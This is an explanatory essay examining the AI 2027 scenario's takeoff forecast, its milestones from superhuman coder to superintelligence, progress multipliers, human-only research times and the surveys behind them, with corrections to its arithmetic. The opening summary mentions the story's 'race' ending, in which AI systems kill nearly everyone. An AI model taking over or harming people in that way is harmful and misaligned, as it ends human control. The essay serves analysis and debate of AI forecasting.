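# How AI 2027 models the jump from automated coding to superintelligence

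## The four milestones and the calculation that links them

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about the near future of artificial intelligence, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming in March 2027 and then the rest of its research. By December of that year, they outdo the best humans at every cognitive task. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, the company presses on and its AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to a safer design and people keep control.

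The events of 2027 in the story rest on an estimate of how fast AI could improve once AI does most of the improving. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the story, estimates the time from an AI that matches the best human programmers to a general superintelligence, a period that people in the field call "takeoff". Its median estimate is about one year, with wide error margins. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who tops the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, divided the parameters between them for lack of time. The result leans towards Kokotajlo's views, though both found it plausible.

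In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the calculation with a more elaborate one, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The original still has an advantage for judging the claim of a one-year jump, because it has few enough inputs to examine one at a time.

### Software progress on fixed hardware

Developers can improve AI systems by using more computing power ("compute") to train and run them, or by finding better algorithms and data, which produce a more capable system from the same compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the first hardware and the second software. AI Futures Project's web edition of *AI 2027* estimates that each accounts for about half of current progress.

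The takeoff forecast covers only software, because feedback is faster there than in hardware. A company that discovers a better training algorithm can use it almost immediately to train a better AI, which can then look for the next algorithm. A better chip design doesn't help until factories have produced the chips in large numbers, which takes much longer. If AI is going to speed up its own development within months, it will have to do so mainly through software. A process in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more hardware is called a software intelligence explosion.

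In the calculation, OpenBrain gets no new chips after March 2027, either for training or for experiments. A real company would keep buying them. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this assumption as a limitation of their work, and they think some growth in hardware would make a takeoff within a year more likely.

### What counts as reaching each milestone

The forecast starts from the superhuman coder (SC). A company has an SC when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing the coding tasks in AI research, on average, 30 times faster than the company's top coder. Coding here means implementing experiments, not coming up with them or deciding which to run first.

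The factor of 30 applies to the time a task takes, excluding time spent waiting for experiments to run, so an agent need not think or type 30 times faster than a person. One agent may consist of several copies of a model working together. The agents must also together be able to match other top coders with different specialities. The 5% is roughly the share of compute that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected companies to be using for such work by then. "30 times as many" is relative to the staff the company would have had on 2025 trends without automation, so that a company cannot meet the standard by firing people.

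In the story, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 by March 2027. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Those 50,000 coders are about 30 times the research staff that AI 2027 projects for the company, which implies a staff of about 1,700.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing what to study. The number of copies and the speed stay the same, but the comparison is now with the best human AI researcher. An SC may still fall short of this, mostly in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. Coding is part of AI research, so every SAR is also an SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a 15% chance that the first SC will already be an SAR.

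A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is an AI whose lead over the best human AI researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one at the same company. The leads are measured in logarithms, so doubling a lead means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher's work is worth 4 times the median researcher's, an SIAR's work is worth 4 × 4 = 16 times the best researcher's. The definition also words this as "2 doublings more", which gives the same answer only when the best researcher's work is worth exactly 4 times the median researcher's. The later arithmetic uses the doubled logarithm. These ratios compare the value of the labour before any shortage of compute limits it. The requirements of 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies still apply.

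Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends the rule to every cognitive task. Its lead over the best human professional is twice as large as that professional's lead over the median professional, who is now the median of the entire field instead of one company's staff.

A company could in principle check whether it had an SC or an SAR by giving the AI and its best employees the same tasks. An SIAR is harder to recognise because its definition relies on extending a scale fitted to human researchers well past the best of them, on the assumption that equal distances there mean the same as they do within the human range.

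### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a progress multiplier to describe how much each of these AIs would speed up research. They compare two versions of the same company, one that uses AI to improve its algorithms and one that is not allowed to. The multiplier is the number of weeks the company without AI would need to match one week of software progress at the company with AI. In the story, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and 10 in June.

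AI researchers can hardly work without any AI, so the company in the "without AI" condition may still run experiments on AI models and use them in fixed roles, such as generating training data. It may not use them to think up, rank or code experiments. Neither version of the company may increase its compute by more than about 1%. Both also start from the staff and computing power that AI 2027 projects for OpenBrain, whichever real company is in question. Without that last rule, firing obsolete researchers would sharply raise a company's multiplier even if its AI stayed the same.

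A multiplier of 100 means that AI improves 100 times faster than it would if unaided humans continued the research from the same point. As Steve Newman stresses in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an outside analysis of the scenario, this differs from 100 times today's pace, because the easy discoveries may be gone by then. In an example from the AI Futures Project, ordinary research has been halving the cost of training a model like GPT-4 every year when the multiplier jumps to 100. The cost then halves every 3.65 days. But if humans would have hit hard limits after another five to ten years, the AIs hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days, and the halving stops.

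The multiplier applies only to software progress, while the supply of compute keeps growing at its old pace. Software accounts for half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 5. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the story's SC speeds up software progress 4 times and overall progress roughly 2 times.

### From human years to calendar time

The calculation is the same for each of the three gaps between milestones, and it starts with a thought experiment. For the first gap, OpenBrain has just built an SC but cannot use it. The same researchers, on the same hardware, must reach an SAR without training anything on more compute than the SC required. The years they would need are the human-only time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate it partly by judging which skills would still be missing and partly, for the later gaps, with a formula for diminishing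 returns.

AI 2027 then estimates the multipliers for the AIs at the two ends of the gap, using small surveys of AI researchers and rough breakdowns of how research time is spent.

The remaining calculation converts human years into calendar years, in its simplest form by dividing them by how many times faster AI makes research. Lifland gave a rough example from memory on episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. If humans would need three years and the AI makes research five times faster, the step takes three fifths of a year.

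The human-only time can be divided by the multiplier because both numbers refer to the same stage of research. The human-only time already allows for good ideas becoming harder to find as research advances, and the multiplier compares aided and unaided researchers who face the same remaining problems. Lifland told AXRP that the group's separate forecast of when an SC would arrive did not allow for diminishing returns. The group assumed that a multiplier of 2 meant software would progress twice as fast, which he now regards as a mistake.

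The multiplier also rises between milestones. From SC to SAR, the simulation increases it from 5 to 25 by equal ratios, so it is about 11 midway. Four human years would take 0.8 calendar years at a constant multiplier of 5 and 0.16 at a constant 25. The calendar time must fall between the two, and the simulation's median is 0.3 years, or between three and four months.

| Milestone | Date in the story (race ending) | Progress multiplier | Median human-only time to the next milestone |
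|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

The 4 years in the top row apply only if the first SC is not already an SAR.

The human-only times add up to 118 years of unaided research on frozen hardware, which the forecast compresses into about one year. The last gap accounts for 95 of those years, yet the simulation's median for crossing it is 0.16 years, or two months. The first gap accounts for 3% of the total but takes 0.3 years, about as long as the second. The early multipliers therefore largely determine how many months the takeoff lasts. The claim that it ends in superintelligence so soon depends on multipliers in the hundreds and thousands, for AIs unlike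 any researcher anyone has observed.

The three median durations add up to nine months. The median total is longer, at about 13 months, because each gap has a long tail of slow outcomes and a single slow gap is enough to delay ASI. In the full simulation, the 80% interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

### How the forecast relates to the story

The story also allows nine months, from March to December 2027, but this is a coincidence. The forecast's median date for ASI is April 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they kept adjusting their estimates after fixing the story's sequence of events, and that their uncertainty makes the story's dates nearly as plausible as their medians. The group's summaries use the later date. AI Futures Project's *Research* page has superintelligence arriving in 2028, and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more readable, put it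 at "early 2028" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The multipliers also differ slightly, with 4 for the SC in the story and 5 in the forecast.

Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues finished the takeoff forecast late, when making the story's takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The forecast influenced how they spaced the milestones relative to one another, but otherwise it served mainly to explain their reasoning. The story's dates therefore don't independently support the forecast, and a missed date in the story would not by itself refute it.

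The calculation assumes that an SC exists in March 2027. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a separate supplement, addresses whether one will. Even in April 2025, the authors did not think this was more likely than not. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for an SC to arrive, but Lifland's median was 2030.

The one-year takeoff forecast depends on when the SC arrives. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the SC came later, their takeoff forecast would lengthen as well, because difficulty in reaching the SC is evidence that progress beyond it will also be difficult. Their replacement model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, so by their own reasoning the one-year figure cannot simply carry over.

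## The years human researchers would need for each step

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to get from an SC to an SAR by asking what an AI that already codes as well as the best human might still lack. They considered four possibilities and gave each a probability and an estimate of the time humans would need without AI help.

| What separates the SC from an SAR | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
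|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Skills that need new training environments, but no more compute than the SC took | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Skills that need new training environments and more compute | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific problem that engineering alone won't solve | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |

They then replaced the last three rows with a single curve that has a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. The curve is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, which allows some very long times. Combining the three rows directly gives the same median but a 90th percentile of about 12 or 13 years, so the simplification slightly shortens the slow outcomes. Including the 15% chance of no gap lowers the overall median to a little over 3 years.

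For this step, Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for diminishing returns only by intuition, in their guesses about how many years each case would take.

### What a superhuman coder might lack

The 15% probability of no gap comes mostly from uncertainty about predicting AI. People have often guessed wrong about which skills would be hard to automate, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. Training on coding might carry over to the rest of research. Or great engineers and great scientists might plan, and notice that they are stuck, in much the same way, and differ mainly in what they know. These are reasonable grounds for a small probability, but if nobody can tell which skills will be hard, the remaining ones could also be much harder than expected.

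Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that, more often, the SC will lack skills because its training never taught them. AI companies teach such skills in training environments, which are collections of tasks with some way of scoring the AI's attempts. To turn an SC into an SAR, engineers might build environments in which the AI manages a team of SCs to replicate a paper or improve on the best published result. If training on these environments takes no more compute than training the SC did, the work is designing, building and testing them, which the forecast estimates would take human engineers one to four years.

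Training in the new environments could also take much more compute. An SC might learn from medium-sized coding projects that would take months of work, while an SAR might have to learn from large research projects that take a team of agents the equivalent of years. With its hardware frozen, the company can't add compute, so it has to wait until better algorithms raise its effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) enough to run the training.

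Kokotajlo and Lifland don't specify how much more compute they mean. If research halved the compute needed for training every year, five years would cover a 32-fold gap and fifteen years would cover a gap of about 33,000-fold. That pace is optimistic, because past efficiency gains came while companies were also adding compute for experiments, which the thought experiment rules out.

In the remaining 30%, the SC's methods cannot produce an SAR at any affordable scale. Research may require learning from few examples, and that ability may depend more on the AI's basic design than on the tasks it trains on. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a barrier like this to take years to overcome, "but not decades". As a precedent, they say game-playing AI went from AlphaGo to EfficientZero in about a decade. AlphaGo first beat a professional Go player in 2015, after training on millions of positions from human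 games. EfficientZero learned Atari games in 2021 from about two hours of play each. The interval was closer to six years, which is near their estimate of 5.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, because many laboratories contributed to that progress while their computing power grew enormously. The forecast depends on what one company could do with a fixed staff and fixed hardware. The precedent was also chosen after the fact, from a field where researchers succeeded.

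Kokotajlo still took this kind of barrier seriously eight months later. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 account of its replacement model, he said it was especially plausible that current AI is limited in learning efficiently from little data and in continuing to learn on the job. He wouldn't have been very surprised if AI had come only a small fraction of the way to human level in either. He also thought that AI might reach human level within a few years, and that it might automate nearly all AI research without doing so, since a company can pool what thousands of deployed agents learn.

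### Research has no equivalent of a passing test

Programmers can often check code by running tests. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a research idea was worth pursuing, so it is unclear what a training environment should reward. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that this could be "a huge conceptual blocker", but they argue that the SC must already have overcome something similar, because automatic tests can't settle whether code is secure, clean and does what the scientist in charge intended. The method used to train the SC to meet those standards might, with some tinkering, also work for research. If it doesn't, the gap is a scientific problem and belongs in the last row of the table.

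The analogy holds only in part. A scientist who asked for code can usually tell within hours or days whether it does what they wanted. Learning whether a research direction is valuable may take months of expensive experiments, and a bad result doesn't show whether the idea or its execution was poor. A training method that relies on quick human verdicts could therefore produce an SC but not an SAR.

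Some of the environments that Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest do have answers to check against. An AI could predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or an AI whose training data ends six months ago could predict which research has since proved most promising. A large company could use its years of past experiments for the first exercise, but new experiments would draw on the same fixed supply of compute. The second exercise rewards an AI for agreeing with what the field did, and gives no credit for a better idea that nobody tried.

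Researchers have barely begun to study how well such training would work. Lifland told AXRP that the speed at which AIs improve at research taste as they become more capable "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least", and he suggested testing them on predicting experimental results. The forecast's split between engineering (55%) and science (30%) was not based on any such measurements.

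Kokotajlo and Lifland give one more argument for short times. They think most barriers that would prevent an SAR in 2027 would also have prevented the SC that the forecast assumes for March of that year. This is a good argument about barriers that coding and research share, such as an inability to carry out long projects. It is weak for the lack of a ready way to check research, because coding mostly doesn't have that problem.

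The scientific case affects the slow outcomes much more than the typical outcome. If its median were 30 years instead of about 5, with the same proportional spread, the median for the whole step (excluding the 15% chance of no gap) would rise from 4 years to a little over 6, and the 90th percentile would rise from about 13 years to nearly 50.

### Extrapolating from the first step to the second

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the step from SAR to SIAR with a formula instead of a list of missing skills. The formula uses one extra reference point, an AI as good at research as OpenBrain's median researcher. Given how the forecast defines an SIAR, the distance from SAR to SIAR is twice the distance from this AI to the SAR on a logarithmic scale.

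The formula assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the AI's research ability by a fixed amount. Cumulative effort means all the work done so far to improve AI software. Going from the best researcher to SIAR takes twice as many doublings as going from the median researcher to the best.

Two inputs are enough to convert this into years. The first is the research effort already accumulated when the automated median researcher arrives. The forecast puts this at 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call a quick estimate. The second is the time humans alone would need to get from there to the SAR, with a median of 5 years.

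The 5-year estimate builds on the earlier guess of 4 years from SC to SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the automated median researcher to arrive up to three calendar months before the SC. They count those months as up to three human-only years because an SC multiplies progress by 5, but three months times 5 is only 15 months. The error has little effect on the estimate, since adding zero to 15 months to 4 years still gives roughly 5.

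With *S* for the accumulated effort and *t* for the years from median researcher to SAR, the formula is:

human-only time from SAR to SIAR = (*S* + *t*) × 2^(2·log2((*S* + *t*)/*S*)) − (*S* + *t*)

In the forecast's main example, *S* is 10 and *t* is 5. Effort grows from 10 to 15 years on the way to the SAR, a factor of 1.5, or about 0.6 doublings. The next step needs twice as many doublings, so effort must grow by the square of that factor, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, to reach 15 × 2.25 = 33.75 years. Subtracting the 15 years already completed leaves about 19.

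In the second example, *t* is 10. Effort doubles from 10 to 20 on the way to the SAR and then has to quadruple to 80. The step to SIAR therefore takes 60 years, three times as long as in the first example, although only one guess was doubled.

The forecast's final estimate comes from running the formula over a range of values for *t*, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The estimate has a median of 19 years and an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. Accumulated effort has a milder effect than *t*. With *t* at 5, changing accumulated effort from 10 years to 5 would give 30 years, and changing it to 20 would give 14 years.

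The formula also adds quantities in different units without converting them. The accumulated effort is in years of research at the 2025 pace, while the 5 years are years of work by OpenBrain's larger 2027 staff. If the 2027 staff did twice as much research per year, their 5 years would count as 10. The step to SIAR would then take 60 years at the 2025 pace, or 30 years of their own time, instead of 19.

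### What r measures

The formula's main assumption is that each doubling of cumulative research effort gives the company a fixed number of doublings in AI research ability. This number is called the returns to research effort, or r. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the AI four times as good at research.

Once AI does all the research, r determines whether progress on fixed hardware speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of ability requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each takes more work than the last. But the AI doing the work is twice as productive after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. At r = 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. At r = 4, each doubling takes about 0.6 times as long as the last, and at r = 0.5, each takes twice as long.

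Kokotajlo and Lifland obtained *r* by working backwards from their guess about *t*. Based on a small survey of researchers, they estimated that the automated median researcher and the SAR are about a factor of 5 apart, which is 2.3 doublings. In the main example, 0.6 doublings of effort produce those 2.3 doublings of ability, so *r* is 2.3 ÷ 0.6, or about 4. In the second example, one doubling of effort produces the same gain, so *r* is about 2.3.

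The same arithmetic works for any other value of *t*:

| Years from median researcher to SAR (*t*) | Doublings of effort | Implied r | Years from SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 17 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 4.0 | 19 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 60 |
| 25 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 394 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1,200 |

The forecast's 80% interval for *t* covers the rows from 1 to 25 years, and *r* is above 1 in all of them. The value of *r* would fall below 1 only if people needed more than 40 years to get from the median researcher to the SAR, and the forecast's curve puts the chance of that at only about 5%. A guess about how long one stretch of research would take therefore implies that AI's self-improvement would very probably accelerate.

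Calculating the human years from an estimate of r gives much longer times. Tom Davidson, whose earlier takeoff model made the same assumption about diminishing returns, put r at 1.2 by 2025. With that value and the same factor of 5, the step from median researcher to SAR takes 28 human years instead of 5, and the step to SIAR takes about 520 instead of 19.

The AI Futures Project conceded in December 2025 that the forecast's r was "crudely estimated" from the first human-only time. The same account gives other values for r, 2.77 and 1.56 at different points in the model, which make each doubling take between 0.64 and 0.78 times as long as the last. Progress still accelerates at those values, but less than with an r of 4.

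### Where the estimates are fragile

The formula for the years from SAR to SIAR assumes that r stays the same across both steps, so r doesn't appear in it and only the ratio between the two distances matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect r to fall as AI approaches the limits of what software can do, but they treat it as constant because they think the change will be small "on short timescales".

But the relevant scale here is accumulated research, and AIs can do decades' worth of human research in a few calendar months. In the main example, total research effort more than doubles between SAR and SIAR. That step takes 19 human years with r at 4, but would take 29 if r fell to 3 and 60 if it fell to 2.

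Errors in the first guess also affect the later estimates. The simulation gives *t* a correlation of 0.8 with the time from SC to SAR, so when the first step is slow, the second usually is too. The 95-year estimate for the last step, from SIAR to ASI, then uses the second step's result as an input. The forecast is inconsistent about the first guess, giving its 90th percentile as 10 years in the table and 20 years in the passage that derives *t* from it.

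The forecast includes one outside estimate for the second step, from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Their combined estimate was 11.5 human-only years if an SAR arrived in 2027, with a range of 1.75 to 27. The central figure is within a factor of two of the formula's 19, which is some reassurance. The top of their range is far below the formula's 380 years, so they saw much less chance of a very slow step.

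Lifland has since called the human-only times the biggest weakness of the method. He told AXRP that he and Kokotajlo could survey researchers about the multipliers, for example by asking how much slower their work would go with a tenth of the compute, but that he found it hard to know how even to ask about human-only years. Researchers can draw on experience to answer the compute question, but none has spent years improving an AI better than any yet built, on fixed hardware and without the AI's help. Some of the numbers for human-only years came from Kokotajlo's ideas, and Lifland extrapolated roughly from those to the later milestones.

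## The assumed speedups from a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher

To turn these human years into calendar years, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a multiplier of 5 for the SC and 25 for the SAR. They got the 5 by multiplying guesses about the different ways plentiful coding would help. The same method gave an implausible answer for the SAR, so they based the 25 on two other methods that start from small surveys.

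### Why faster coding speeds up research much less

In AI research, a researcher chooses an experiment, an engineer writes the code, the code runs on the company's chips for hours or weeks, and people then interpret the result and decide what to try next. A superhuman coder (SC) takes over the coding and can monitor the experiments as they run. In the typical case Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine, elite human scientists still decide what to study, and each directs a large team of agents.

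Coding takes up much of this loop. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers for the research group Epoch AI and reported the results in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They described planning and coming up with hypotheses as vital but fairly quick, and coding and debugging as slow, even for senior researchers. Their answers about sample tasks in implementing experiments and fixing errors suggested that an AI able to do such tasks might take over half of a researcher's current working hours.

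Given an SC's speed, skill and number of copies, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding as a whole goes about 100 times faster.

If coding takes half of a project's time, making it 100 times faster only about doubles the project's speed, because the other half takes as long as before. If coding takes 70% of the time, the project finishes 3.3 times as fast. Saved coding time alone would give a fivefold speedup only if coding took 81% of the time, well above the half that Owen's interviews suggest. A multiplier of 5 therefore requires the SC to improve the rest of the loop as well.

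The supply of chips makes this harder. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, most of the company's compute goes into one big training run, and its research teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week. Between those runs, it does even smaller tests to find bugs, and the ideas that work move up to larger tests and eventually into the big run. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments. Few chips sit idle, so faster coding can't produce many more experiments of the same kind and can help only by letting the company learn more from each hour of chip time.

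### How the forecast arrives at 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland list four ways a superhuman coder (SC) could produce the assumed speedup, and one way it might do worse than human engineers.

The largest item is flexible prioritisation, with an assumed speedup of 1.5 to 3 times. For example, suppose a company gives its most valuable team 20% of the compute. Giving that team all of it today might make its project go only 1.5 times faster, because there would be little important work to run on the chips while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one ended, so the project could go about 5 times faster. The company could then finish its most important project first and move on to the next.

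The company gains from doing its projects one after another, each at five times the speed, only if some projects matter much more than others or if the result of one helps it plan the next. Five equally useful projects done this way take as long as the same five done side by side at normal speed.

Smaller experiments add a factor of 1.2 to 2. When compute is the main constraint, a version of an experiment that uses less compute saves time, and plentiful coding makes it easier to find one. The company can also shift towards work that needs little compute, such as building elaborate scaffolds, which are software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

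Less waste adds another factor of 1.2 to 2. Superhuman coders (SCs) can check every experiment for bugs before it starts and watch it while it runs. At frontier companies, even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching. An SC could fix some problems almost immediately and stop an experiment as soon as the outcome was clear.

Experiments could also test several variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations, which adds a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. However, the SCs are copies of each other and may share blind spots. A human engineer who gets stuck can ask a colleague with a different perspective, but an SC can only ask the remaining humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow a factor of 0.8 to 1 for this lack of diversity.

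The five ranges combine to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. The interval is this narrow because the calculation assumes that errors in the five guesses are independent. But the same people made all five guesses, so if they were too optimistic about one factor, they were probably too optimistic about others. Multiplying the five low ends gives 1.9, and multiplying the five high ends gives 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that they are more uncertain than the interval implies.

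Kokotajlo and Lifland then considered factors missing from the list. Superhuman coders could build richer training environments, which would make the trained models more capable without any new scientific insight, and would help a little with choosing experiments. But the time people spend thinking and planning might become the main constraint sooner than expected. They settled on a speedup of 5, which they call "just a guess".

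Lifland has since told AXRP that in the group's newer model, even unlimited coding labour speeds up software progress only about 15 times if research taste and experiment compute (the computing power available for research experiments) stay the same. The company could then code anything instantly, but it would be no better at choosing which experiments to run.

### What five researchers expected from each factor

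Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that offer a partial check on these factors. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine an AI company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much intellectual labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent pace, and the copies would run on additional compute.

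The interviewers asked about the overall pace of progress and four sources of efficiency, which roughly match the four gains Kokotajlo and Lifland list. "No bugs" is the closest match for less waste.

| | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments | Better allocation of resources | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
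| Researcher 2 | 1.5 to 2 | less than for bugs | more than for bugs | about the same as for bugs | 3.3 |
| Researcher 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 | 20 |
| Researcher 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively speeds things up" | "doesn't matter very much" | 10 |
| Researcher 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 | 3 |
| *Takeoff forecast, SC only* | *1.2 to 2* | *1.1 to 1.5* | *1.2 to 2* | *1.5 to 3* | – |

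The last column shows how many times faster each researcher expected progress to be over the shortest period they discussed. For example, Researcher 1 expected three years of ordinary progress to take two years.

The answers on allocation fit the forecast least well. Researchers 1, 4 and 5 expected little gain from better allocation, and the two who gave numbers put it below the forecast's range, even though they were imagining far more labour than an SC provides. One view in the interviews was that companies already allocate their chips very carefully, especially for large experiments. Researcher 3, however, expected a gain of at least tenfold. The question was about better allocation in general and didn't mention putting all of a company's compute behind one team, so some researchers might have given a higher figure if they had considered that.

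Opinions were similarly split over smaller experiments. These mostly take coding time, so a company with fast coders could run many more of them. But some methods work only at a large scale. One researcher said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, might not have improved GPT-2, even though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A company that relied on small tests could discard a method like that.

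It's unclear from the interviews whether a speedup of 5 is about right for a superhuman coder (SC). Multiplying the four factors gives 1.9 for Researcher 1 and about 1.5 for Researcher 5, but between 400 and 20,000 for Researcher 3. Most of these answers also describe how much faster the experimental part of a project would go, so their product overstates the speedup for the whole project.

### The estimate of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher

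A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) automates the whole research loop, including the choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated its multiplier the same way they had for the superhuman coder (SC), by listing what it would add beyond the SC's multiplier of 5.

| What an SAR adds | Factor |
|---|---|
| More flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 |
| Debugging the design of experiments and stopping them early | 1.5 to 3 |
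| Still smaller experiments | 1.5 to 3 |
| Still more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Better research taste from more thinking | 2 to 8 |
| Better research taste from more able researchers | 1.5 to 5 |
| Blind spots from lack of diversity | 0.3 to 1 |

The total, including the superhuman coder's contribution, is 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland set this total aside because it "feels too high".

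The speedup estimates may count some gains twice, because several items appear on the lists for both the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher. Flexible prioritisation, for example, contributes a factor of 1.5 to 3 on each list, or 2.25 to 9 in total. But in the forecast's own example, the top team starts with 20% of the compute, so its share can rise at most fivefold.

People also seem to give larger answers when they estimate a total piece by piece. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the five researchers in the Forethought interviews estimated separate factors that multiply to about 14 on average, but put the overall speedup at about 5 when asked directly.

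Both problems also affect the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5. That number comes entirely from the method that Kokotajlo and Lifland reject for the superhuman AI researcher, and they acknowledge that this is a reason to think 5 may be too high.

### Building up to 26 from a poll about compute

The second method starts with a simpler company and changes it in steps until it has SARs. In the first step, a digital copy that works 30 times faster replaces each researcher and engineer. The chips don't get any faster, so the copies have only a thirtieth of a human researcher's compute for each hour of work they experience. The speedup is therefore 30 times the fraction of their normal progress that researchers would make with a thirtieth of the compute.

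To estimate that fraction, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, people said how much faster their research would go with 10 times more compute. About 26% said less than 1.2 times as fast, 37% said between 1.2 and 2 times, and 37% said more than 2 times. The median was towards the high end of the middle range.

In a Slack poll, AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with more or less compute. With 10 times more, the median estimate was only 1.18 times their normal speed. With a tenth, it was 0.6 times, with answers from 0.2 to 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the sample size as six, but the six numbers for the second question came from five answers, one of which included separate figures for theoretical and empirical research.

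The second question is the one that matters here, and only the Slack poll asked it. The safety researchers seemed to use less compute than the people in the Twitter poll, who may in turn use less than researchers at frontier companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 by judgement. They assumed that every tenfold cut in compute reduces speed by the same factor, and extended the result to a thirtyfold cut:

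fraction of normal speed = 0.4^(log10 30)

AI 2027 gives the answer as 0.22, which makes the speedup 30 × 0.22 = 6.6, or about 7. But the formula gives 0.26, so the speedup should be 7.7, which rounds to 8.

The error is small compared with the uncertainty about the 0.4. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had kept the poll's median of 0.6, the same formula would have given a speedup of 14. The poll's lowest answer, 0.2, would have given 2.8.

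The formula may overestimate how much speed researchers keep when their compute is cut. In the Slack poll, a tenfold cut in compute slowed research more than a tenfold increase sped it up, which suggests that each further cut slows research more than the last. In that case, a thirtyfold cut would leave researchers with less than 26% of their normal speed, and the published 7 could be more accurate than the corrected 8.

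After making the estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland remembered that AIs don't sleep or take breaks, so an AI that works 30 times faster than a person might in effect be 60 or 100 times faster. Lifland would therefore raise the estimate from 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo would keep it at 7, because working around the clock is worth less than thinking faster and because the poll asked only about a tenfold cut.

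The next step adds 30 times as many workers. They can't run 30 times as many experiments, but they can design each one more carefully, stop it sooner and analyse it better. They can also pursue research that needs few experiments, such as theory or interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this triples the pace of progress, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6 times.

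AI 2027 then raises every worker to the level of the company's best, which multiplies the speedup by 2.5 (1.25 to 5). This factor is the square root of 6.25, the median answer in AI 2027's own small survey of how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

The last step is a penalty for diversity. A company whose researchers are all equally good still has people with different ideas, whereas SARs are mostly copies of one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this multiplies progress by somewhere between about 0.25 and 0.95. The middle of that range, in proportional terms, is 0.49, so the penalty roughly halves the total:

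7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49 ≈ 26

The 90% interval is 8 to 139. Correcting the arithmetic would make the central estimate 28. Using Lifland's preferred value of 10 for the first step would make it about 37, and using the unadjusted median from the Slack poll would make it about 52.

### Adjusting the interview answers to get 24

The third method uses the direct answers from the Forethought interviews, in which researchers imagined a company that already has 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. The five answers range from 1.5 to 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland took a geometric mean, which suits quantities that multiply, and got about 5. The last column of the interview table gives the same result. Some researchers also gave an answer for ten years' worth of progress, and substituting those answers changes the mean very little.

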